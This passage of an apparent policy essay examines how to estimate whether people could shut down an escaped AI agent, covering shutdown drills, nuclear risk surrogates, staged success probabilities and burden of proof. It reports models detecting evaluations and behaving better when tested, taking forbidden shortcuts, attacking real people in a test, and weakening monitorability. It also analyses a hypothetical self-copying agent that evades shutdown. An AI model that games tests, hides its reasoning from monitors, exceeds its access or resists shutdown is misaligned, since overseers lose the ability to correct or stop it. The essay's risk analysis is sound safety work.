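Holding drills with real AI systems, as engineers do with valves, could provide better evidence. This assumes that the system behaves in a drill as it would in an emergency, the same assumption that failed in the valve comparison.

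That assumption is getting harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

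A model could consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it did believe it, it could behave no differently. Evidence on whether behaviour changes is less complete. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined signals inside the same model. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, those signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. The essay criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

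*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, the model did so in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they concern cheating, not shutdown.

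Shutdown drills could seriously overstate an agent's compliance if it can recognise them. Suppose an agent always stops when it recognises a drill but resists half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 96 drills out of 100, it will stop in those 96 and in about two of the other four. Its measured compliance would be 98 per cent, but in a real emergency it would stop only half the time. More drills of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate of 50 per cent.

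The organisers may not be able to spot the problem by reading the agent's reasoning after each drill, because the agent may act on a suspicion that it is in a drill without writing that suspicion down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

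Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

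For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. The same advice applies to shutdown drills, where resistance should count for more than compliance. An agent that stops may have done so because it recognised the drill. But an assessor shouldn't dismiss resistance just because the agent thought it was playing a game, since it might think the same during a real emergency.

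The incident also shows that realistic tests can be dangerous. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards in its July tests so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities, and those tests led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. A realistic emergency drill would need a capable agent, working tools and perhaps a connection to the outside world, so a government that staged an escape to practise stopping it could cause a real one.

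Observing models in ordinary use avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside prepared tests and adversarial audits. Ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although a model that treats any situation as a possible test may treat ordinary use the same way. But ordinary use seldom includes a serious attempt to shut down a model that is resisting, so the records show how often models misbehave but not how hard they would be to stop.

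Some drills don't need the agent. The three cloud companies could run 30 copies of harmless dummy software and time how long it takes, at three in the morning, to find the copies, reach someone with the authority to act and close the accounts. The dummy software can't recognise the drill, and the companies would learn a good deal about the staff, the contact lists and the equipment. Like the partial tests of HSE's valve, these drills would be incomplete, because they wouldn't test the agent's reaction.

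Operators could also make use of the agent's suspicion by holding frequent drills that follow the same routine as a real shutdown. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then have a reason to stop in the real case too. This works only if the agent can't tell a drill from a real shutdown. A company can make one closed account look routine, but an agent with 40 copies might notice that three companies had closed its accounts in the same minute, which is unlikely in a drill unless the companies regularly practise together.

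## How can a risk assessment use a quantity that nobody can observe?

Drills and exercises can test parts of a shutdown, but nobody can observe *P*, the chance that a determined attempt would succeed, until someone makes the attempt. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem because reactor accidents that kill many members of the public are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them. Engineers therefore use damage to the reactor's core as a surrogate end state.

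### How core damage stands in for deaths

American analysts divide the calculation into three levels, according to *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a paper from the industry research body EPRI. Level 1 estimates how often accidents would damage the core. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would then escape, and how often. Level 3 estimates the effects on people's health. Each further level takes more work and can add more uncertainty.

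The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants a plant to add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of fatal cancer, which is an added risk of 2 in a million a year. Checking this directly would take a Level 3 analysis, so the NRC also set a simpler surrogate objective, that accidents should damage a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. For deaths soon after an accident, the goal is a yearly risk of at most 5 in 10 million for someone living within a mile. The surrogate for this goal is that a large release of radioactive material, too early for people to evacuate, should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

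A surrogate like this needs a known link to the harm. One analysis, based on severe accidents at a plant in Virginia, put the chance that a large early release would kill a nearby resident at about 3 per cent. At a plant right on the limit, that resident's yearly risk would be

> 0.00001 × 0.03 = 0.0000003

or 3 in 10 million, which meets the goal. A later study of another set of accidents put the same chance at 1.5 in a million, which is 20,000 times lower, mainly because people would have time to leave. EPRI concludes that the frequency of large early releases may not be a very meaningful measure. The industry has an interest in finding wide margins, and the lower figure comes from a single plant. Even so, a limit of one release in 100,000 years means something very different under the two estimates.

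Surrogates also leave out some hazards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that risk studies counted only damage to the core, although used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious hazard. A surrogate may also suit only one kind of machine. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) treats the NRC's two surrogates as specific to light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water, and discusses a broader measure for rules that would cover other designs.

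### What lost shutdown ability would need

Irrecoverable loss of shutdown ability would have to be an event to serve the same purpose in a risk assessment as core damage. Core damage happens at a particular time, so analysts can estimate its frequency, whereas lost ability is a condition in which *P* is below the threshold *p*. An assessor can turn this condition into an event by asking how likely *P* is to fall below *p* during the coming year. Suppose that one in 1,000 agents of some type would spread so far within a year that a determined attempt to stop them had less than an even chance of success. The one in 1,000 corresponds to the core damage frequency, while the even chance is the threshold *p* and is only part of the event's definition.

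"Irrecoverable" also needs a time limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failing to recover by some date does not establish that recovery is impossible, and advises assessors who measure only failure by a date to report it that way. For the 40-copy agent, an assessor can try to estimate whether any attempt begun this month would leave no copy running a year from now. Anyone who claims that nobody will ever stop the agent has to explain why no future method would work.

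For lost shutdown ability to work as a surrogate, most of the harm would also have to result from it. But an AI system could do all its damage while it was still easy to switch off, either because it wrecked a power grid in ten minutes or because people never chose to stop it. These cases are like the fuel in the storage pools, and a regulator who watched only for lost shutdown ability would miss them. The NRC's use of two surrogates suggests that adding a separate measure for harm that happens too fast for any shutdown would partly solve this problem.

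It is harder to estimate how often losing the ability to shut down a system leads to harm. There is no figure comparable to the 3 per cent, because nobody has observed a group of unstoppable AI systems and counted how many caused a disaster. The 40-copy agent might never do anything worse than send junk mail. An assessor can still set an upper limit on the risk. If a certain kind of disaster can happen only after people have lost the ability to shut a system down, the disaster can't be more likely than that loss.

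A regulator who considers losing control of an AI system a harm in itself can set limits on the loss of shutdown ability without first predicting deaths. Barrett and colleagues describe this view. NRC (1998) staff considered a similar idea when they discussed whether to raise core damage from a subsidiary objective to a fundamental safety goal, which would make it something to avoid for its own sake.

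Operators who damage a reactor core eventually find out, as they did after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but people can lose the ability to shut down an AI system without ever finding out. Time alone may therefore not correct a bad estimate.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, made one of the first serious attempts to apply the nuclear industry's method to AI. They note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI model this way. The model may also develop ways of failing that no diagram includes. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

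Their method therefore uses coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and requires assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions. Bands work well for the yearly frequency of lost ability, where the difference between one in 100 and one in 10,000 matters a great deal. They are less useful for *P*, because a shutdown attempt with a 40 per cent chance of failing falls into the same band as one with a 60 per cent chance, even though a 50 per cent threshold would separate them.

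### Dividing the attempt into stages

An attempt to shut down an AI system is easier to analyse in parts than the system itself, because much of the attempt consists of people, legal powers and equipment that assessors can examine separately. Suppose an assessor makes a new assessment of the 40-copy agent by estimating the chance of success at each of four stages.

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
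| Someone detects the agent | 0.9 |
| Someone with authority orders a shutdown in time | 0.7 |
| Searchers find every copy | 0.6 |
| The means of shutdown work on the copies found | 0.8 |

If the stages are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

> 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They report that most current models for this kind of calculation assume independence, an assumption that is rarely justified because an AI system's abilities tend to improve together. For example, an agent that is good at hiding its copies is probably also good at defending them.

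Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely cases, detection fails in 10, authority in 30, the search in 40 and the means in 20. If no two failures occur in the same case, the failures cover all 100 cases and the chance of success is 0. If all the other failures fall within the 40 cases where the search fails, the remaining 60 cases succeed. Without information about how the failures depend on each other, the chance of success could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.6.

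The answer is unlikely to be at either end of the range, but it could be closer to one than the other. A skilful agent could cause several stages to fail at once, which would make failures coincide more often. Trade-offs between stages would have the opposite effect. For example, a slow, thorough search may find more copies but give the agent time to disable the means of shutting them down, so the search and the shutdown would tend to fail on different occasions.

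Bunching has an effect here that is the reverse of its effect on backup valves, where a shared weakness makes the whole arrangement less reliable. When every stage has to work, it is better on average for failures to coincide. Suppose that half of such agents are weak and half are strong. Against weak agents the search succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the means always work. Against strong ones the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.8, but the chance that both stages succeed is

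> (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.54

instead of the 0.48 that independence would give. This is little comfort to a government facing a strong agent, against which the two stages succeed together only 18 per cent of the time.

An assessor can avoid the problem by asking for the chance that each stage succeeds *given that the earlier ones have*. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that every stage succeeds, however the stages depend on one another. But the people who supply the figures then have to estimate how likely searchers are to find every copy of an agent after someone has detected it and a minister has ordered the searchers to stop it, which is harder to picture than a search in general.

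Adding detail to the model makes this worse. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs of parameters that might depend on each other grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with four stages has six pairs, and one with ten stages has 45. They also report that some workshop participants doubted whether complicated models are worth building from so little data, since the extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

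*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the problem similarly, into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. "Understanding" is a useful addition, since the players in RAND's exercises detected an attack a week before they knew its source. The paper also breaks its conditions for intervening into six factors. Four concern observing the system, locating it, having authority and interrupting it, so the stages already cover them. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system and whether independent fallbacks exist. These belong under the cost ceiling *C* because they affect how much damage a shutdown would do.

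The paper offers the six factors as a way to organise an assessment and says they do not provide a calibrated index. This is sensible because the same change can help or hinder a shutdown. A spare system can keep a hospital running during a shutdown, but spare copies of the agent make the shutdown harder. The paper also warns, in its discussion of risk in general, that multiplying factors together gives zero whenever one factor is zero. That result is nearly right for the four stages, but an automatic spending limit might cut off an agent that nobody had detected. A complete model would therefore need a separate branch for shutdowns that happen without anyone noticing the danger.

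### Adding the chance that anyone tries

A counterfactual definition that stipulates a determined attempt assumes that the first two stages have succeeded: someone has noticed the agent, and someone with authority has given the order. Only the search and the means remain, so *P* is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if they are independent. If their dependence is unknown, *P* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a much narrower range than before.

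Such a range can be enough to show whether the government has the ability to shut the agent down. However the two stages depend on each other, the government has the ability if *p* is 0.4 or lower and has lost it if *p* is above 0.6. Dependence matters only for thresholds in between, where the assessor has to choose a figure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models used to set or enforce thresholds may need conservative assumptions, while rougher estimates may do for setting priorities. On that advice, a regulator would use 0.4 to decide whether the ability exists, and an official comparing ways to spend money could use 0.48.

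The probability that the agent actually stops is lower than *P*, because the attempt may never happen. If the stages are independent, it is

> 0.63 × 0.48 ≈ 0.30

where 0.63 is the chance that someone both detects the agent and orders the shutdown in time. If people mostly notice clumsy agents, attempts will succeed more often than 48 per cent of the time in the cases where anyone makes one. The second figure should then be the chance of success in those cases.

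Reporting only one of the two numbers can mislead an official about where to spend money. The next table shows the effect of making one stage certain to succeed and leaving the others unchanged, assuming the stages are independent.

| Stage made certain | Chance that the agent stops | *P* under the definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Detection | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Authority in time | 0.43 | 0.48 |
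| Finding every copy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Means working | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Finding every copy is the best investment on both measures. Clearer legal authority is the second best for stopping the agent, but it does not change *P*, because the definition already assumes that someone gives the order. A government that judged its programmes only by whether it could still shut the agent down would therefore have no reason to clarify the law.

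Rankings like these may be more trustworthy than the estimates they are based on. Jackson and colleagues propose building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Two models might produce very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same measure as the most helpful.

### Asking experts for the numbers

This kind of modelling needs a source for its four figures. Carlucci and colleagues considered using it for loss of control inside AI companies and concluded that every step fails. There are no past disasters to draw on, there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps, and tests of what AI models are inclined to do are still too immature to use as inputs. They declined to rank the hazards they found because estimates made from public information alone would falsely appear to have a quantitative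 basis.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is more optimistic. Its method starts with the risk that would exist without AI, using historical rates where possible, and then estimates how much AI adds. The paper acknowledges that loss of control has no such baseline, because the problem does not exist without AI. Estimates for shutdown therefore depend more on expert judgement.

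The study checked whether an expert reviewer was paying attention. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed 12 probabilities, including three that the researchers had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, because people often approve plausible numbers, but the check involved only one person, in a field with a long record of real attacks. It would be worth repeating with shutdown estimates. If specialists accepted a 0.9 chance of finding every copy of an AI system as readily as a 0.6 chance, the figure would reflect little knowledge.

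Jackson and colleagues describe three possible sources of estimates. Relevant specialists are the most credible, but few of them also understand AI. Generalists with a good forecasting record may do as well on some questions, though nobody knows whether this extends to highly technical ones. AI models acting as experts are cheap to run, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate well with human ones. But they are an awkward choice here because an assessor would be asking an AI model how hard it is to shut down AI models, and Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give biased or even strategic answers.

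People usually decide whose estimates to trust by comparing the estimates with what happens. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. There may never be a record of lost shutdown ability to check against, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the estimate.

A question can be impossible to settle because of its wording. The Forecasting Research Institute traced a significant part of one disagreement about AI risk to differing predictions about what METR would find about AI systems' autonomy before 2030. One criterion was that systems operating outside a controlled environment could "successfully resist attempts to shut them down".

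A reader of this work thought the criterion could mean two very different things. In the easier version, a system places copies of itself with several cloud companies, using different payment methods, so that the remaining copies can replace any that someone deactivates. In the harder version, it breaks into secure private computing clusters and runs there in a decentralised way, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than meeting the other criteria.

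The 40-copy agent might meet the first reading, because it already runs at three cloud companies and on rented servers. It has done nothing to meet the second. Two forecasters using different readings might therefore give probabilities of 90 and 5 per cent, even if they agreed about everything the agent could do. Neither reading specifies who makes the "attempts", and outlasting one company's fraud department is much easier than outlasting a coalition of governments. If the eight parameters were filled in, the forecasters would at least be answering the same question.

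Forecasters would still have no way to find out who was right about a quantity that nobody can observe. Some forecasters have proposed "resolution councils", panels that would study a question after the deadline and give their best estimate as the official answer. This works well when the facts exist but take effort to collect, such as how much governments spent on training AI. For questions about hypothetical risks, the proposal's supporters concede that a council might know no more than the forecasters did, which partly defeats the purpose. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinions, and they could score well by making the same mistakes as the panel.

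A panel would be more useful if it could learn things that the forecasters couldn't. It might have the right to inspect cloud companies' records, interview the staff who would carry out a shutdown, and hire a team to attack the plan. Its members could also give a separate answer for each stage, with reasons, so that confidence about one stage didn't hide doubts about the others. For some stages, forecasters can also answer questions that will be settled, such as whether searchers will find all 30 dummy copies within a week. A forecaster who does well on many such questions deserves more trust on the one that nobody can settle, though only to the extent that a real agent behaves like the dummies.

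### Substitutes that anyone can check

Given these difficulties, a regulator might prefer to replace *P* with something observable. The best argument for this is that *P* gives an assessor too much freedom. An assessor who wants to reassure the public can pick a powerful actor, a high cost ceiling and a favourable assumption about dependence, while one who wants to alarm the public can do the opposite. With the same four stage estimates, one could report 0.6 and the other 0. By contrast, two inspectors who count the same machines should get the same number.

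The Institute for Security and Technology built its warning scale from observed behaviour. The scale uses seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and acquiring resources without permission. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of them, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 3 can apply when the same system shows two or more together. At Level 4 they are widespread, and may come with measurable harm or signs that systems are hiding what they do.

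The 40-copy agent probably belongs at Level 3 or above, since it has taken computing power without permission and made copies that could help it survive. Officials could reach that conclusion in an afternoon, and it is a good reason to act. But the level would be the same whether or not anyone knew where the two disks were, and even if the uncooperative country changed its mind and seized the eight servers' power supply, ready to cut it off on request. The scale measures how worrying the evidence is, so agents at the same level can differ greatly in how hard they are to stop.

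The scale also includes a line beyond which people can't restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". This is a counterfactual test that limits the means of restoration, and no count of incidents can show when a system has crossed the line. The Institute takes no position on the present level of risk. It warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

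Counting independent copies comes closer to what a shutdown attempt would face. Suppose that copies run at *n* independent sites and that an attempt has the same chance *s* of shutting down each one. Then

> *P* = *s*ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5, people lose the ability at 69 sites if *s* is 0.99, 14 if it is 0.95, and seven if it is 0.9. Any legal limit on the number of machines therefore depends on an assumed value of *s*. The number of sites also depends on which copies are independent. The 30 copies at cloud companies might count as three sites, because each company can close all its accounts together, while 30 copies on 30 people's computers would count as 30.

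A legal limit would also change what people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem that a substitute measure can track what matters until someone has a reason to improve its value. A company facing a limit of 100 machines could run 99 larger ones, and so could an agent that knew about the limit.

Control-loop analysis starts from the people who are supposed to be in charge. It uses STPA, a method for finding hazards that is part of a safety engineering approach called STAMP. Analysts diagram who controls what, which commands each controller can give, and what information each controller gets back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late.

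Carlucci and colleagues applied this to a generic AI company whose staff use an AI coding agent. One hazard was that the safety team sends its "Kill Instance" command only after the agent has produced something harmful. They traced this hazard to two kinds of delay. The team might know that it should act but have to wait for the company's decision procedure (the authority stage of the worked example), or the warning might be stuck in a queue (the detection stage). Either delay can occur without any part breaking.

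Such an analysis turns up several things that an auditor can check. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the share of the agent's activity that someone monitors, and the number and age of exceptions to its restrictions. They also found that the companies' published rules give someone the authority to expand an AI system's use temporarily before an audit, but name nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. Companies may have such a person without saying so, and a regulator could already ask them whether they do.

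The same work is relevant to dependence between safeguards. One set of company policies shapes how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when the monitoring system raises an alarm. If staff relax those policies over months because they are busy and nothing has gone wrong, all four safeguards weaken together. An assessor who multiplied separate probabilities for the four safeguards would not account for this.

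Control-loop analysis gives no probability, and different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different diagrams. Barrett and colleagues developed their version for a simple arrangement with one control system. They leave cases with several AI agents or no single controller for later work, and the 40-copy agent has both features. They also call it an open question whether the method would apply to AI with general abilities at or above human level. The study of gradual drift is also limited, as Carlucci and colleagues state, because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

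Observable measures are probably most useful as evidence about *P*. Carlucci and colleagues refer to monitoring that takes about 30 minutes, and sending the agent's weights to a new server takes a little over two hours. An alarm after half an hour would therefore leave time to interrupt the transfer, if someone acted on it. If the company's records showed that staff usually took three hours to respond, the assessor should lower the estimate. The records would also matter to a regulator who distrusted estimates and simply required a response within an hour.

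### Who has to prove it

Any rule will sometimes be wrong, and the choice of rule partly determines who is harmed by the mistakes. The public bears most of the harm if officials wrongly believe that they can shut a system down. If officials restrict a system because they wrongly believe that they can't shut it down, the harm falls mainly on its developer and on people who would have benefited from it.

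| Rule | Likely mistake | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presume the ability exists until an attempt fails | Relying on a shutdown that wouldn't work | The public |
| Use the best estimate of *P* | Either, depending on who chooses the assumptions | Usually whoever had no say in them |
| Use an observable limit | Missing small, well-hidden systems and restricting large ones that are easy to stop | The public in the first case, developers and users in the second |
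| Presume the ability lost until someone demonstrates it | Restricting systems that people could have stopped | Developers and users |

The first reason for the last rule is that a developer is better placed than the public to supply evidence. It knows where its system runs, employs the people who would stop it, and can pay for drills. Members of the public have none of these advantages, although they would suffer if the shutdown failed. Requiring proof from a developer also gives it a reason to build systems that are easy to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology adds a reason for caution, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should compel governments to act.

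How cautious an assessor should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that relying on a shutdown that wouldn't work does nine times as much harm as restricting a system that people could have stopped. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that people can shut the system down. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − *c*) from treating this ability as intact and *c* from treating it as lost, so the assessor should treat it as intact only if *c* is above 0.9. An assessor with no good evidence should not be that confident, so presuming loss is reasonable under these assumptions. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, any confidence above one half would be enough to treat the ability as intact.

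Critics can reply that proof may require a great deal of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shutdown procedure works at least 90 per cent of the time, a company would need 29 successful drills in a row, because a procedure that worked exactly 90 per cent of the time would pass all 29 slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. To show a success rate of at least 99 per cent, it would need 299. Even then, the company would have shown only that the procedure works in drills, which an AI agent may recognise as drills. If the standard were strict enough, no developer could meet it, and the rule would amount to a ban that nobody had voted for. With a loose standard, companies would demonstrate whatever was easiest, such as stopping one copy on their own machines.

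Nuclear regulation offers one way to handle safety claims that cannot be fully proven. In 1980 an expert committee advising the NRC proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside reactors. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee thought it difficult to show with very high confidence that a large-scale fuel melt would happen much less than once in 10,000 years, partly because of sabotage and earthquakes. It therefore also proposed a limit on the chance of a large radioactive release if the fuel had already melted, so that safety would not depend entirely on preventing the melt. Similarly, a regulator could accept imperfect evidence that a developer can shut down an AI system, and also require hospitals and power companies to be able to run without that system.

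The committee also set two numbers for each risk, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. For shutdown, a regulator might forbid a developer to release a system if *P* was below 0.5 even on favourable assumptions. It might allow release without further conditions if *P* was above 0.95 even on unfavourable ones. In between, the developer could release the system to a limited number of customers while it gathered better evidence. This would spread the harm from mistakes more evenly than a single threshold would, and a developer just short of the higher number would know what it had to improve.

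A presumption of loss works best before a system is released, when a developer can bear the burden of proof and there is still time to change the design. Once the 40-copy agent is loose, nobody can prove that it can still be stopped, and officials who presumed that it couldn't be might not try. With *P* at 0.48, they would give up an almost even chance of stopping it. The presumption should therefore govern what developers may release and how much governments spend on prevention. Whether to attempt a shutdown is a separate decision, and a government may have good reason to try even if it will probably fail.
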